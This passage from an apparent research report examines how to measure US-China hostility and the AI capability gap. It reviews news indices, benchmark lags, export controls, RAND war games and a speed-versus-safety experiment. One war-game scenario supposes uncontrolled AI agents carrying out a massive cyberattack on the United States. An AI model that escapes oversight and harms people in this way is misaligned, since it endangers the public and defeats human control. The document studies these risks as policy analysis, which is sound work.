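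Sources within one country can also disagree. In *The China Backlash*, Geyiktepe and Rodrik (2026) measured how often and how favourably American texts mentioned China. Presidential documents have become steadily more negative since the early 2000s, a trend that began well before Donald Trump took office. Congress, newspapers, social media and think tanks were already negative in earlier decades, and Geyiktepe and Rodrik found no sign that presidents had led the rest of the country.

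This can be reconciled with the rise in the newspaper-based tension index over the same years, because the index counts articles, and newspapers could publish more of them without becoming harsher. The dates are also compatible, since a slow decline that began in the early 2000s could have turned into lasting hostility in 2018. But for much of this period the president was friendlier to China than the press was, so a newspaper index is a poor guide to the attitudes of presidents, who decide whether to sign an agreement on AI.

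*One Sentiment, Multiple Interpretations* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) compared the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, with posts on the question-and-answer site Zhihu from 2011 to 2022. Both became more negative about the United States, but for different reasons. The newspaper blamed American democracy for social problems, including some that Western liberals also criticise, while the posts mixed ideas from several political camps. Public hostility can limit what a government dares to concede, so an analyst may want to measure hostility in both sources. Neither reveals what leaders think in private, and a government may exaggerate its anger to get a better deal.

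### Events and votes

Statements are only part of how states treat each other. GDELT, a project that monitors news around the world, records who did what to whom and scores each event on the *Goldstein scale*, from −10 (most hostile) to +10 (most cooperative). Pang's *GDELT US-China Bilateral Events Database* contains 1,772,126 events between the United States and China from January 1979 to April 2026. It gives a monthly average score for each direction, so an analyst can compare how China treats the United States with how the United States treats China.

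Average event scores can mislead. Suppose one month contains a military attack, scored −10, and nine friendly meetings, scored +1 each. The average is −0.1. If the next month contains ten diplomatic protests, scored −2 each, the average is −2, and the month without an attack looks far more hostile. Event counts can also mislead, because they can rise when news outlets publish more reports, even if governments do nothing new.

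*Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade* divides GDELT's hostile events into fighting, military posture, sanctions-related tensions, and routine diplomacy. It finds that over the past decade, governments have increasingly used economic pressure in place of military confrontation. This matters for AI because chip restrictions are a form of economic pressure. An index that gives most weight to military events could show relations improving while governments shifted their rivalry to technology.

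CEPII, a French research centre for international economics, also uses GDELT for its *IntenSE* database. It takes the articles that mention both of two countries and calculates the share that are negative, which it calls the *shade* of the relationship. If 300 of 1,000 articles mentioning both the United States and China in a month are negative, the shade is 0.3. CEPII calculates separate figures for statements, actions and violence. A second measure, *intensity*, is the share of all articles about one country that also mention the other. News indices commonly change with the amount of coverage. Separating shade from intensity helps with this problem, because the shade stays the same if newspapers lose interest and print half as many articles of each kind.

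Chevalier, Crozet and colleagues (2026), who built this database, estimate in *Trade under Tensions* that a rise in tension of one standard deviation reduces trade as much as a tariff of between 0.06 and 8.19 percent, depending on how they set up the calculation. The highest estimate is more than 130 times the lowest, even though trade is one of the best-recorded activities in the world. Nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes, so an estimate of how tension affects their probability would be far less certain.

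Journalists' choices do not affect votes at the United Nations, but a simple count of disagreements depends on the agenda. If the General Assembly votes more often on a subject that divides the United States and China, they will disagree more often even if neither changes its views. Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten published a method in 2017 that avoids this problem. It places every country on a line and uses all countries' votes to estimate how far each has moved from year to year. The distance between two countries represents how much their foreign policies differ. *Assessing Structural Geopolitical Risk* (Jiménez, Sarasa-Flores and Ugarte-Ruiz, 2026) cites later work by Bailey and Voeten in which pairs of countries that were further apart had more military disputes.

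Countries can vote differently without being hostile to each other. India often votes against the United States, but American officials do not worry about an Indian victory in AI as they do about a Chinese one. Most votes also take place in December, so a measure based on votes can't register a crisis in April.

Political scientists also use a measure that changes even more slowly. Stafford and colleagues point to work by Gary Goertz and Paul Diehl, who identify rivals by counting *militarised disputes*, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. In one well-known version, two states are enduring rivals if they have had at least six such disputes over at least 20 years. This separates lasting rivals from states that had a single dispute, and it doesn't depend on this year's news. But it can't show whether relations were worse in 2026 than in 2024, and it would miss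 two states that competed bitterly over AI for a decade without a militarised dispute.

Jiménez and colleagues, at the research arm of the bank BBVA, take the slow approach further. They argue that news indices tend to fall once the public loses interest, even if the causes of conflict remain. Their yearly index combines a country's domestic conditions, such as weak courts, political polarisation and military spending, with the same conditions in other countries. It gives more weight to countries that are nearby, are militarily important or vote differently from that country at the UN. By 2025 the worldwide index had returned to about its late Cold War level. The index measures how dangerous a country's surroundings are, and would need considerable changes to measure hostility between a single pair of countries.

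### One dispute on several indices

The trade dispute that began in 2018 shows how much the choice of index matters, because most of the series cover it.

| Indicator | What it shows for 2018 to 2020 |
|---|---|
| American documents | A lasting adversarial turn in March 2018 |
| Chinese documents | A lasting adversarial turn in May 2019 |
| Tension index, all articles | Spikes in December 2018 and in May, June and September 2019, with the highest value in March 2020 |
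| Tension index, words for new barriers | High throughout 2018 and 2019 |
| Tension index, words for uncertainty | A spike in March 2020 |
| GPR index | No spike in common with the tension index |

An analyst testing whether hostility made American laboratories less careful would look for a change in their behaviour in 2018 with one of these series, in 2020 with another, and not at all with the GPR index. The March 2020 peak is a particular problem because it came from an argument about a virus, which gave no one an obvious reason to hurry an AI system.

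The 2025 dispute was sharper. By 12 April, ten days after Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world, the United States was charging 145 percent on Chinese goods and China 125 percent on American ones, according to Fortune's *Investors flee U.S. assets but Chinese markets shrug off Trump’s 145% tariff* (2025). BOFIT (2025), a Bank of Finland institute that studies emerging economies, reported that an index of trade policy uncertainty had reached a record of about 1,800. The tension index published in 2024 ends before these events, although its method would have registered them. The language-model index for pairs of countries would have excluded most of them, for the reason given above.

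An index that counts news articles could fall while a tariff is still in place and the governments involved are as hostile as before. A 145 percent tariff is news in the week a government imposes it, but much less so six months later. According to BOFIT, the Chinese government said there was no point in raising tariffs further, since the existing ones had already stopped most imports from the United States. At that point there were no new tariffs between the two countries for the press to report.

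Indices of trade uncertainty are the most up to date, but they measure hostility least directly. Baker, Bloom and Davis, in *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index*, put uncertainty about trade policy in American newspapers at 1,214 in August 2026 and 1,401 in September, the month Trump and Xi Jinping met. The index covers American trade with every country, so the rise doesn't show that the summit made relations worse. Their *Trade Policy Uncertainty Index* for newspapers in mainland China fell from 757 in November 2025 to 324 in February 2026. This fall could mean that relations had improved or that people had got used to the tariffs.

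An analyst also cannot compare the levels of different indices. In *Trade Policy Uncertainty (TPU) Index*, Caldara, Iacoviello and colleagues set 100 to mean that one percent of articles discuss trade policy uncertainty, while 100 on the tension index is that index's own average. An analyst therefore cannot tell which is worse from a reading of 300 on one and 150 on the other.

### Counting talk of an AI race

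None of these indices is about AI. The tension index covers currency, human rights and the South China Sea as well as technology, so it could rise during a quarrel over Tibet while the two countries were making progress on AI safety. It could also fail to rise if trade relations stayed calm but officials became convinced that AI would decide who dominated the century.

An alternative is to count how often people describe AI as a race. In an early attempt, *Mainframes* (2020), Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology analysed more than 4,000 English-language articles published over seven years. The number of articles that presented AI as a competition grew, but their share of all articles about AI shrank, so whether race talk appears to be rising or falling depends on which measure is used. The study predates both ChatGPT and the American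 chip restrictions of October 2022, so it is now useful mainly as a warning about method.

Counting the word "race" also fails to distinguish essays urging governments not to race from those urging them to win, because both use the word equally often. A language model could separate the two, much as Iacoviello and Tong's model separates articles about wars from articles about war films. Researchers could also easily adapt the three-list method of Rogers and colleagues by replacing its list of disputed subjects with AI terms. The method would at least restrict the count to tension between the relevant countries.

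Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the narrative of a race to superintelligence comes mostly from the United States, has long argued that such talk is itself dangerous. In a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, he and the philosopher Stephen Cave distinguished the risks of describing AI as a race from the risks of having one. If American officials believe that China is racing, they may loosen safety rules to stay ahead. Chinese officials who see this then have more reason to hurry, which makes the American belief true.

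The main reply is that China does want to lead. Its government set a goal in 2017 of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves accepted that race talk partly reflected real changes in strategy. But wanting to lead in AI is different from racing to build superintelligence. A country can lead by putting ordinary AI into more factories and hospitals than anyone else, and its rivals don't need to skip safety tests in response. Much of the disagreement comes from using "race" for both.

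Another reply is that if Chinese texts contain little talk of superintelligence, officials may be uninterested or they may be discreet. A state that is behind has good reason not to announce that it is trying to catch up, since the leading state might respond with tighter restrictions. Text alone can't show which explanation is right, and spending, chips and the conduct of laboratories are better evidence of what China is doing.

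Counts of race talk are more useful for testing the claim that race talk prompts more race talk. *The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* gives this claim some support, since hostile American statements came before a harder Chinese line. But that result concerns relations in general, and it is unclear whether Beijing was reacting to words or to tariffs. A better test would use only statements about AI and check whether American race talk came before Chinese race talk, or before Chinese decisions to spend more, after controlling for chip restrictions.

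Even a false belief in an AI race can reduce safety effort, so counting American references to such a race could help predict how American companies and officials will behave, but it would be a poor guide to Chinese behavior.

### Using an index in an AI risk model

None of the game models or simulations discussed so far uses an index to set its level of hostility. This must be partly because the scales don't match. An index compares this month's newspapers with an average month's, and converting that comparison into a level of hostility requires a further assumption.

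An index doesn't need converting if the aim is to find out whether hostility affects safety at all. Rogers and colleagues didn't know how much American executives feared China, but they could still test whether companies invested less after tension rose. An analyst could similarly check whether AI laboratories spend less time testing new systems in the months after tension rises.

A similar study of AI laboratories would have far less data. Rogers and colleagues had 414,633 quarterly observations of companies, and the tension index varied over 108 quarters. Only a handful of laboratories build the most advanced AI systems, and only about 16 quarters have passed since ChatGPT was released in late 2022. In that time AI became more capable, commercial competition grew and the US and Chinese governments added restrictions, so a fall in testing would have several possible explanations. The comparison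 would be more convincing if tension had risen and fallen several times while commercial competition stayed much the same, or if laboratories in countries on good terms with both the United States and China had kept testing as before.

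## Measuring how far apart the rivals are in AI

The gap between two rivals in AI has to be measured separately from their hostility. In the spring of 2026, published estimates variously put the best Chinese model 2.7 percent, two months, or eight months behind the best American one. These estimates rely on different tests and calculations, and only some of them are useful in a risk model.

### Points and percentages

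The simplest measure is the difference between the best American and Chinese models' scores on the same day. On the website Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the votes determine each model's rating. In May 2023 the best American model had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026), which took the figures from Stanford University's AI Index 2026. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464, according to The Next Web (2026), which used the same index. On the usual scale for such ratings, people prefer the leader's answer about 85 percent of the time when the lead is 300 points and about 56 percent of the time when it is 39.

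The 2.7 percent figure expresses the same 39-point gap as a percentage, and it means very little. Only differences between ratings matter on this scale, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent without changing any prediction. Percentages from different publishers don't form a trend either. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3 percent and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure had been lower in March.

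The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, uses points that are easier to interpret. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave each AI model a capability θ and each test question a difficulty δ, and assumed that the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ))).

It then chose the values that best fit the results and rescaled them so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

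The size of the gap depends on the tests used. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 96 percent on a university mathematics contest, but on a set of hacking challenges GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 32 percent. A test on which both models score near the maximum can't show which is better. For this reason, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against measuring the gap over several years with one fixed set of benchmarks. Tests become outdated quickly. Accuracy on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, rose from roughly 12 to 66.3 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

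### Months behind

A lag in months instead measures how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. Epoch AI calculates it from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score and finds the last date on which the leading American model was no better, counting scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 was eight months, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half.

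One pair of models illustrates how Epoch's rule converts a gap in points into months. On 23 April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4 in later data from Epoch AI. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot had released three days earlier, scored 151.6, so the gap was 7.8 points. The lag in months is counted from the last day on which no American model scored above 152.6. That was 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. The lag on 23 April was therefore 5.2 months. When the previous Kimi model came out, the gap on that day was smaller in points but larger in months.

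| | 27 January 2026 | 23 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's newest model | Kimi K2.5: 148.2 | Kimi K2.6: 151.6 |
| Leading American model | GPT-5.2 Pro: 154.2 | GPT-5.5 Pro: 159.4 |
| Gap in points | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Last day the American lead was no better | 6 August 2025 | 17 November 2025 |
| Gap in months | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The gap in points grew because the American frontier rose by 5.2 points in those three months and Moonshot's best score rose by only 3.4. The lag shrank because American progress had been uneven. The leading American score had hardly moved between the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and that of Gemini 3 Pro in November, so by gaining 3.4 points Moonshot covered more than three months of American history. A newspaper could truthfully have reported in April that China was catching up or that it was falling further behind. (Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 alone runs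 from 148.4 to 159.3, so neither change is statistically secure.)

A change in the speed of progress has the same effect over longer periods. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that speed, a seven-month lag equals about 8 points. Epoch AI also finds that the speed of progress nearly doubled in April 2024. If a country had stayed seven months behind throughout, its deficit in points would have almost doubled.

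The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. It grows by a day every day that neither country releases a model, and it drops suddenly when a strong Chinese model appears. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index shortly after its release in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). An average over several months is safer than a reading from the week of a launch.

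### The lag of open models is not the lag of China

Many reports confuse China's lag with that of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch found that between January and May 2026 the best open models, from any country, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. A Tom's Hardware article about a Mozilla report has the headline "China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind". Readers who compare that figure with the seven months in Epoch's comparison of the two countries could mistake the difference for rapid Chinese progress.

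Much of the difference comes from the method. When Epoch compares open and closed models, it counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model had to score higher, the lag would be six months. The comparisons also group models differently. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed, but Alibaba released Qwen3-Max only as an online service, and American companies have also released open models. If Meta released its best model openly, the lag of open models could disappear without any change in China.

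The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap only on hacking and related tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind closed models. The lag in most of 2025 had been six to ten months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in that simulation than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier when released. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them, and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

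Kimi K3 shows why that warning matters. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a translation of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, describes it as practically equal to Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of the 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, it never gained full control, while the best American models did so in about 20. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the leading open model on cyber tasks by November was GLM-5.3, also Chinese, which was six to seven months behind. Analysts should use these figures to assess the risk of cyberattacks, but not the risk of an AI that automates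 research.

### What the scores leave out

Developers choose which results to publish. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which committed to its tests in advance and included some that the public can't see, estimated that the model was eight months behind. CAISI is not neutral, since it says its role includes helping to secure American leadership in AI. Its estimate is still more credible than DeepSeek's, because a company can train its models to do well on public tests, and Epoch has seen evidence that open models do worse on private ones.

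Scores exist only for models that outsiders can test. Epoch points out that the leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, business or competitive reasons, so the true American lead may be larger than measured. A Chinese laboratory could also be withholding a strong model, although companies that rely on free releases to attract users have less reason to.

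*Distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on another model's outputs, makes the scores harder to interpret. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models. Distillation can pass on real abilities, but only those that appear in the original model's outputs. Public versions of the best American models have safeguards against helping hackers, so a developer copying them would collect few examples of successful attacks. That might be why Kimi K3 did so much worse on cyber tests than on general ones, and The Decoder also suggests distillation as a possible explanation.

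None of these scores measures how widely AI is used. El Financiero reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models, and that one San Francisco start-up cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by switching to one. Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee in written testimony that China is also putting AI into factories, hospitals and government services under its "AI Plus" initiative, and that its military and security agencies have long wanted it for attack and defence. An army that had fitted an eight-month-old model to thousands of drones could be better placed than one with a newer model still in the laboratory. No public source gives a military gap in months, and the benchmark lag is a poor substitute.

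Deployment affects the risk of war between the two countries, but it has much less to do with who first builds an AI that nobody can control, the event most race models describe.

### Chips, money and people

The other way to measure the gap is to compare what each country puts into AI. The American advantage looks much bigger on these measures than on test scores, but its size varies widely.

| Input | United States compared with China |
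|---|---|
| AI computing power | About 16 times as much |
| Capital spending by the largest technology companies, 2026 | About 7.5 times ($764 billion against $102 billion) |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | About 23 times ($285.9 billion against $12.4 billion) |

The first figure comes from 80,000 Hours. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the other two, taking the spending figure from Goldman Sachs and the investment figure from Stanford. The investment figure exaggerates the difference because Chinese state funds supply money that would come from private investors in America.

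National totals also don't show how the resources are divided. In an undated essay, the AI Futures Project worked with a five-to-one American advantage in computing power but still expected China to be only three to six months behind, because progress depends on how much computing power a single project has. It estimated that Google, probably the American company with the most chips, has only about 15 percent of the world's advanced computing power, and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. China could therefore close much of the gap by pooling its chips in one project. The gap between individual companies is also very wide at present. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

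The Next Web, citing Stanford's index, reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. These figures are compatible because the first counts people arriving and the second counts people who stayed. The fall in arrivals could weaken American laboratories in ten years, but it is a poor measure of the gap this year.

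Electricity is the most misleading input. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but Qian argues that this is not the decisive advantage people often take it to be. Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and power is useless for AI without advanced chips, which China has far too few of. Her argument is right for the next year or two, but it would be weaker for a race lasting a decade, because China might learn to make the chips in that time.

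### How much export controls change the gap

The US government restricts sales of advanced chips to China in order to keep the gap wide. It is hard to tell how well this works. The controls began in October 2022 and Epoch's capability data start in January 2023, so there is no earlier lag to compare with. In Epoch's data, the lag was 14 months in May 2024 and has been shorter for most of the time since. Critics can cite the shorter lag as evidence that the controls have failed, and supporters can answer that it would have shrunk further without them.

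Heffernan reports that the most specific estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It calculated that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months. Since the actual lead was about six and a half months, it concluded that Chinese laboratories close roughly half of the expected gap through distillation. The calculation assumes that nothing else explains the shortfall. But Chinese laboratories also read published research, rent chips abroad and get more out of each chip than they used to, and any of these could explain part of it.

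Anthropic makes a similar case and goes further. It argues that a shortage of computing power holds Chinese laboratories back, and that they have kept up through distillation and loopholes in the controls. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed both routes. It competes with these laboratories and would benefit from the policy, so its figure needs independent support. The Institute for Progress's estimate of 13 months falls within that range, but it is also an extrapolation.

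Chan agrees that chip controls limit Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, but says a shortage of capital limits them too. If money is the tighter limit, relaxing the controls would help those companies less than Anthropic fears, because they couldn't afford many more chips. 80,000 Hours provides some support for this, reporting that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

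Controls may also have pushed Chinese developers to become more efficient. Bloomberg Intelligence contrasts their leaner methods with the American reliance on plentiful Nvidia chips. But once DeepSeek publishes a way to train a model with fewer chips, an American laboratory can use it with many more.

Export controls have probably widened the gap, because even analysts who stress other causes accept that Chinese laboratories are short of chips. Nobody has shown whether they added one month or ten. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that the lag could reach nine months, and named both export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes. If the lag does grow, it will be hard to tell which of the two was responsible, so later data may not settle how much the controls matter.

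### Why rankings of countries don't measure rivalry

National AI rankings add up inputs and outputs of this kind to give each country a score, and the order depends heavily on the weights. Stanford's figures give the United States 96 percent of private investment and China 90 percent of industrial robot installations, as shares of the two countries' combined totals. A ranking that used only these two figures would put the United States ahead by 53 to 47 with equal weights, but China ahead by 61 to 39 if robots counted twice as much as investment. Even within a single component, such as patents, the leader can depend on what is counted. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* reports that China files 69.7 percent of the world's AI patents, but American patents receive more than half of all later citations.

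A ranking scores each country separately, so even with better weights it wouldn't measure the rivalry between two countries. If the United States and China signed an alliance or broke off diplomatic relations tomorrow, their patent counts would stay the same, and so would the ranking. A ranking also doesn't show how far apart countries are, since the country in second place may be a month or ten years behind. It can still help identify which countries are strong enough to include in a race model.

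### Which gap each model needs

The simple race with public information and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* both take the current distance between the two states as an input. A lag in months is the best available measure of that distance, but neither model uses months as its unit. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues described, a lead of 1 equals the advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution. A lag of seven months would therefore be a lead of 0.5 if dropping every precaution saved the follower 14 months. If it saved only three and a half months, the lead would be 2, and the follower couldn't win by being reckless. Researchers have measured the seven-month lag reasonably well, but they haven't measured how much time the follower would save by dropping precautions.

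Gan's simulation also needs the current lead, but its main result depends on how long the follower takes to catch up once the leader halts. Benchmarks can't measure this, because China's lag of about seven months arose while American laboratories kept producing models that Chinese developers could learn from and copy. No leader has stopped for long enough to measure the catch-up time directly. The closest evidence comes from abilities that American companies keep out of their public models, since a follower can't easily copy those. Kimi K3 did poorly on cyber tasks, which suggests that catching up without copying is slow.

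The gap that governments believe exists is the relevant one for predicting what they will do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. She argues that fear of losing sustains the idea of a Chinese victory even though tests repeatedly show China months behind. If she is right, a wider measured gap would not by itself make American officials more willing to slow down. The United States similarly rushed to build missiles in the 1950s even though it was not behind.

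The two sides may also disagree about the size of the gap. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months, while China Daily put it at around 3 percent. The race models with public information assume a single lead that both states know. If Chinese officials thought they were closer than they are, they might try to overtake an American leader that believed its lead was safe. Benchmarks would not reveal this danger because they don't measure what each side believes.

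## Whether rivalry lowers safety effort: war games, experiments and observed conduct

The race models assume that people take fewer precautions when they fear losing to a rival. Researchers can look for this behaviour in war games, in experiments with paid volunteers, and in what AI developers do when a precaution would slow them down. The best test would compare strong and weak rivalry with everything else unchanged. Existing studies rarely make that comparison, so they mostly show how people behave once a race is under way.

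### War games about an AI race

In a war game, people play officials or company leaders and decide how to respond to an invented crisis. In the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising, at least four players or teams compete to build advanced AI. They represent governments, such as those of the United States and China, and companies, such as Microsoft and Baidu. The designers wanted to explore possible futures and make players more aware of catastrophic risks. The second aim suits teaching but weakens the game as a test, because the rules may produce the dangers the designers already expected. The game also always involves a race, so it can't show how careful the same players would have been without one.

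RAND, whose researchers also produced the prisoner's dilemma model, runs a series of exercises called Infinite Potential. Rich Girven, who works on the series, reported 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play across all participants. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Each exercise takes two hours and has 10 to 16 players, and RAND selects them for their careers and knowledge. Many groups play the US president's senior national security advisers. They discuss the crisis over two turns and recommend a response, while notetakers record what they say.

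*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the scenario that bears most directly on rivalry. Players first receive intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on building AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI already and asks for government support. China's moves are scripted, so the exercise can show how Americans might respond to a Chinese programme, but not how the two governments would respond to each other.

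Players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity recommended speeding up American AI or hindering China's. Those who stressed the dangers of AI were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. How bad a player thought a Chinese success would be compared with a disaster is close to what enmity measures, and players given the same intelligence judged this differently. A government's enmity could therefore change when new officials take over, even if relations with the rival stay the same. But the players' views may not have caused their recommendations, since someone who already wanted to race might have played down the danger to justify it.

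The players also disagreed about the size of the first-mover advantage. Those who thought AGI would bring a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is the closest the exercise comes to showing lower safety effort, since those procedures give officials time to notice mistakes. Other popular proposals, such as investing more capital and relaxing energy regulations, would speed up AI without necessarily removing any safety test, so counting every vote for acceleration as a vote against safety would exaggerate the effect of rivalry.

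In the Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND ran four times, a massive cyberattack hits the United States, and at first nobody knows who is responsible. About a week later in the game, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. Smith and colleagues found that players wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A hostile rival could therefore make an AI accident more dangerous by giving officials somebody plausible to blame. However, the players were responding to an attack, so the scenario provides little evidence about whether rivalry would have made them test an AI system less carefully before using it.

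Not all of RAND's exercises are about rivalry. The ten exercises covered in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) had 119 participants and mainly concerned the misuse of AI in biology. RAND designed the series to find out what officials would need in a crisis, and the resulting themes do not estimate how much rivalry changes behaviour.

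The format could produce such an estimate with a small change. RAND could tell half the groups that China had started the $200 billion programme and the other half that Britain had, with the same budget and deadline. If both halves recommended equally hasty responses, the fear of coming second would matter more than hostility, but if only the groups facing China did, hostility would matter more.

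### An experiment with speed and safety

Researchers have more control when volunteers play a simple game for money, but few such experiments include a choice between speed and safety. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each person played a company competing with one other company to develop a technology.

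In every round, both players choose between safe and unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe development moves a player forward one step, and unsafe development one and a half. A safe player earns 1 unit of money that round, or 0.6 if the opponent is unsafe. An unsafe player earns 2.4 units against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one. The race lasts at least five rounds, and after that each extra round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

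A player who wins or ties may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is

(maximum risk) × (share of rounds in which the player was unsafe).

The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the predictions that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that players' general willingness to take risks would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players in the 60 and 90 percent groups chose unsafe development about equally often.

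The rules suggest a reason. The table gives approximate expected earnings, in units, for a race of nine rounds.

| Behaviour | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both players always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe once against an opponent who is always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

One unsafe round is enough to beat a careful opponent, and even in the most dangerous group it carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback. Players could therefore profit from a little recklessness whatever their group's maximum risk. Real developers may face a similar temptation if skipping one test among many lets them release a product first.

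Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after seeing how people behaved in the other two groups. Its average rate of unsafe choices differed from that of the other groups by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. The regressions indicate that people were more reckless when the maximum risk was lower, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

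### Responses to a rival's recklessness

The experiment's more interesting results come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned. They used 2,888 choices by 338 people to look at what players did after seeing their opponent's last move. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. If the chance was 50 percent after a safe move, it would be about 70 percent after an unsafe one.

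The size of this effect depends on the analysis. Some pairs may be more reckless than others, so an unsafe move by one player could predict an unsafe move by the other without causing it. The form of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered allows for such differences between pairs. In it, the odds that a player who had just been safe would make an unsafe move were only 1.3 times as high if the other player had been unsafe, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Without allowing for differences between pairs, the odds were 1.9 times as high. Recklessness probably does spread from one player to the other, but perhaps only weakly.

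The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, is weaker still. When both players had just been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in one analysis. In another, the effect was slightly smaller and could have been due to chance. Among players who had just been unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those further ahead were somewhat more likely to be unsafe again. These results are hard to interpret partly because unsafe players move faster, so recklessness itself puts people ahead. They give only limited support to race models in which the weaker side takes greater risks.

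The experiment also can't show what rivalry does, because every pair competed under the same conditions. A winner who avoided a setback typically earned about 110 units, a loser earned about 10, and a player who suffered a setback earned nothing. On the scale of the race models, these payoffs correspond to an enmity of about 0.9 for everyone. Giving losers an extra 80 units would lower it to about 0.2, and comparing the two versions would test the models' main assumption directly. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier contest experiments in which people often took more risk when the winner received a larger share of the prize. Those experiments are better evidence that a large first-mover advantage reduces caution.

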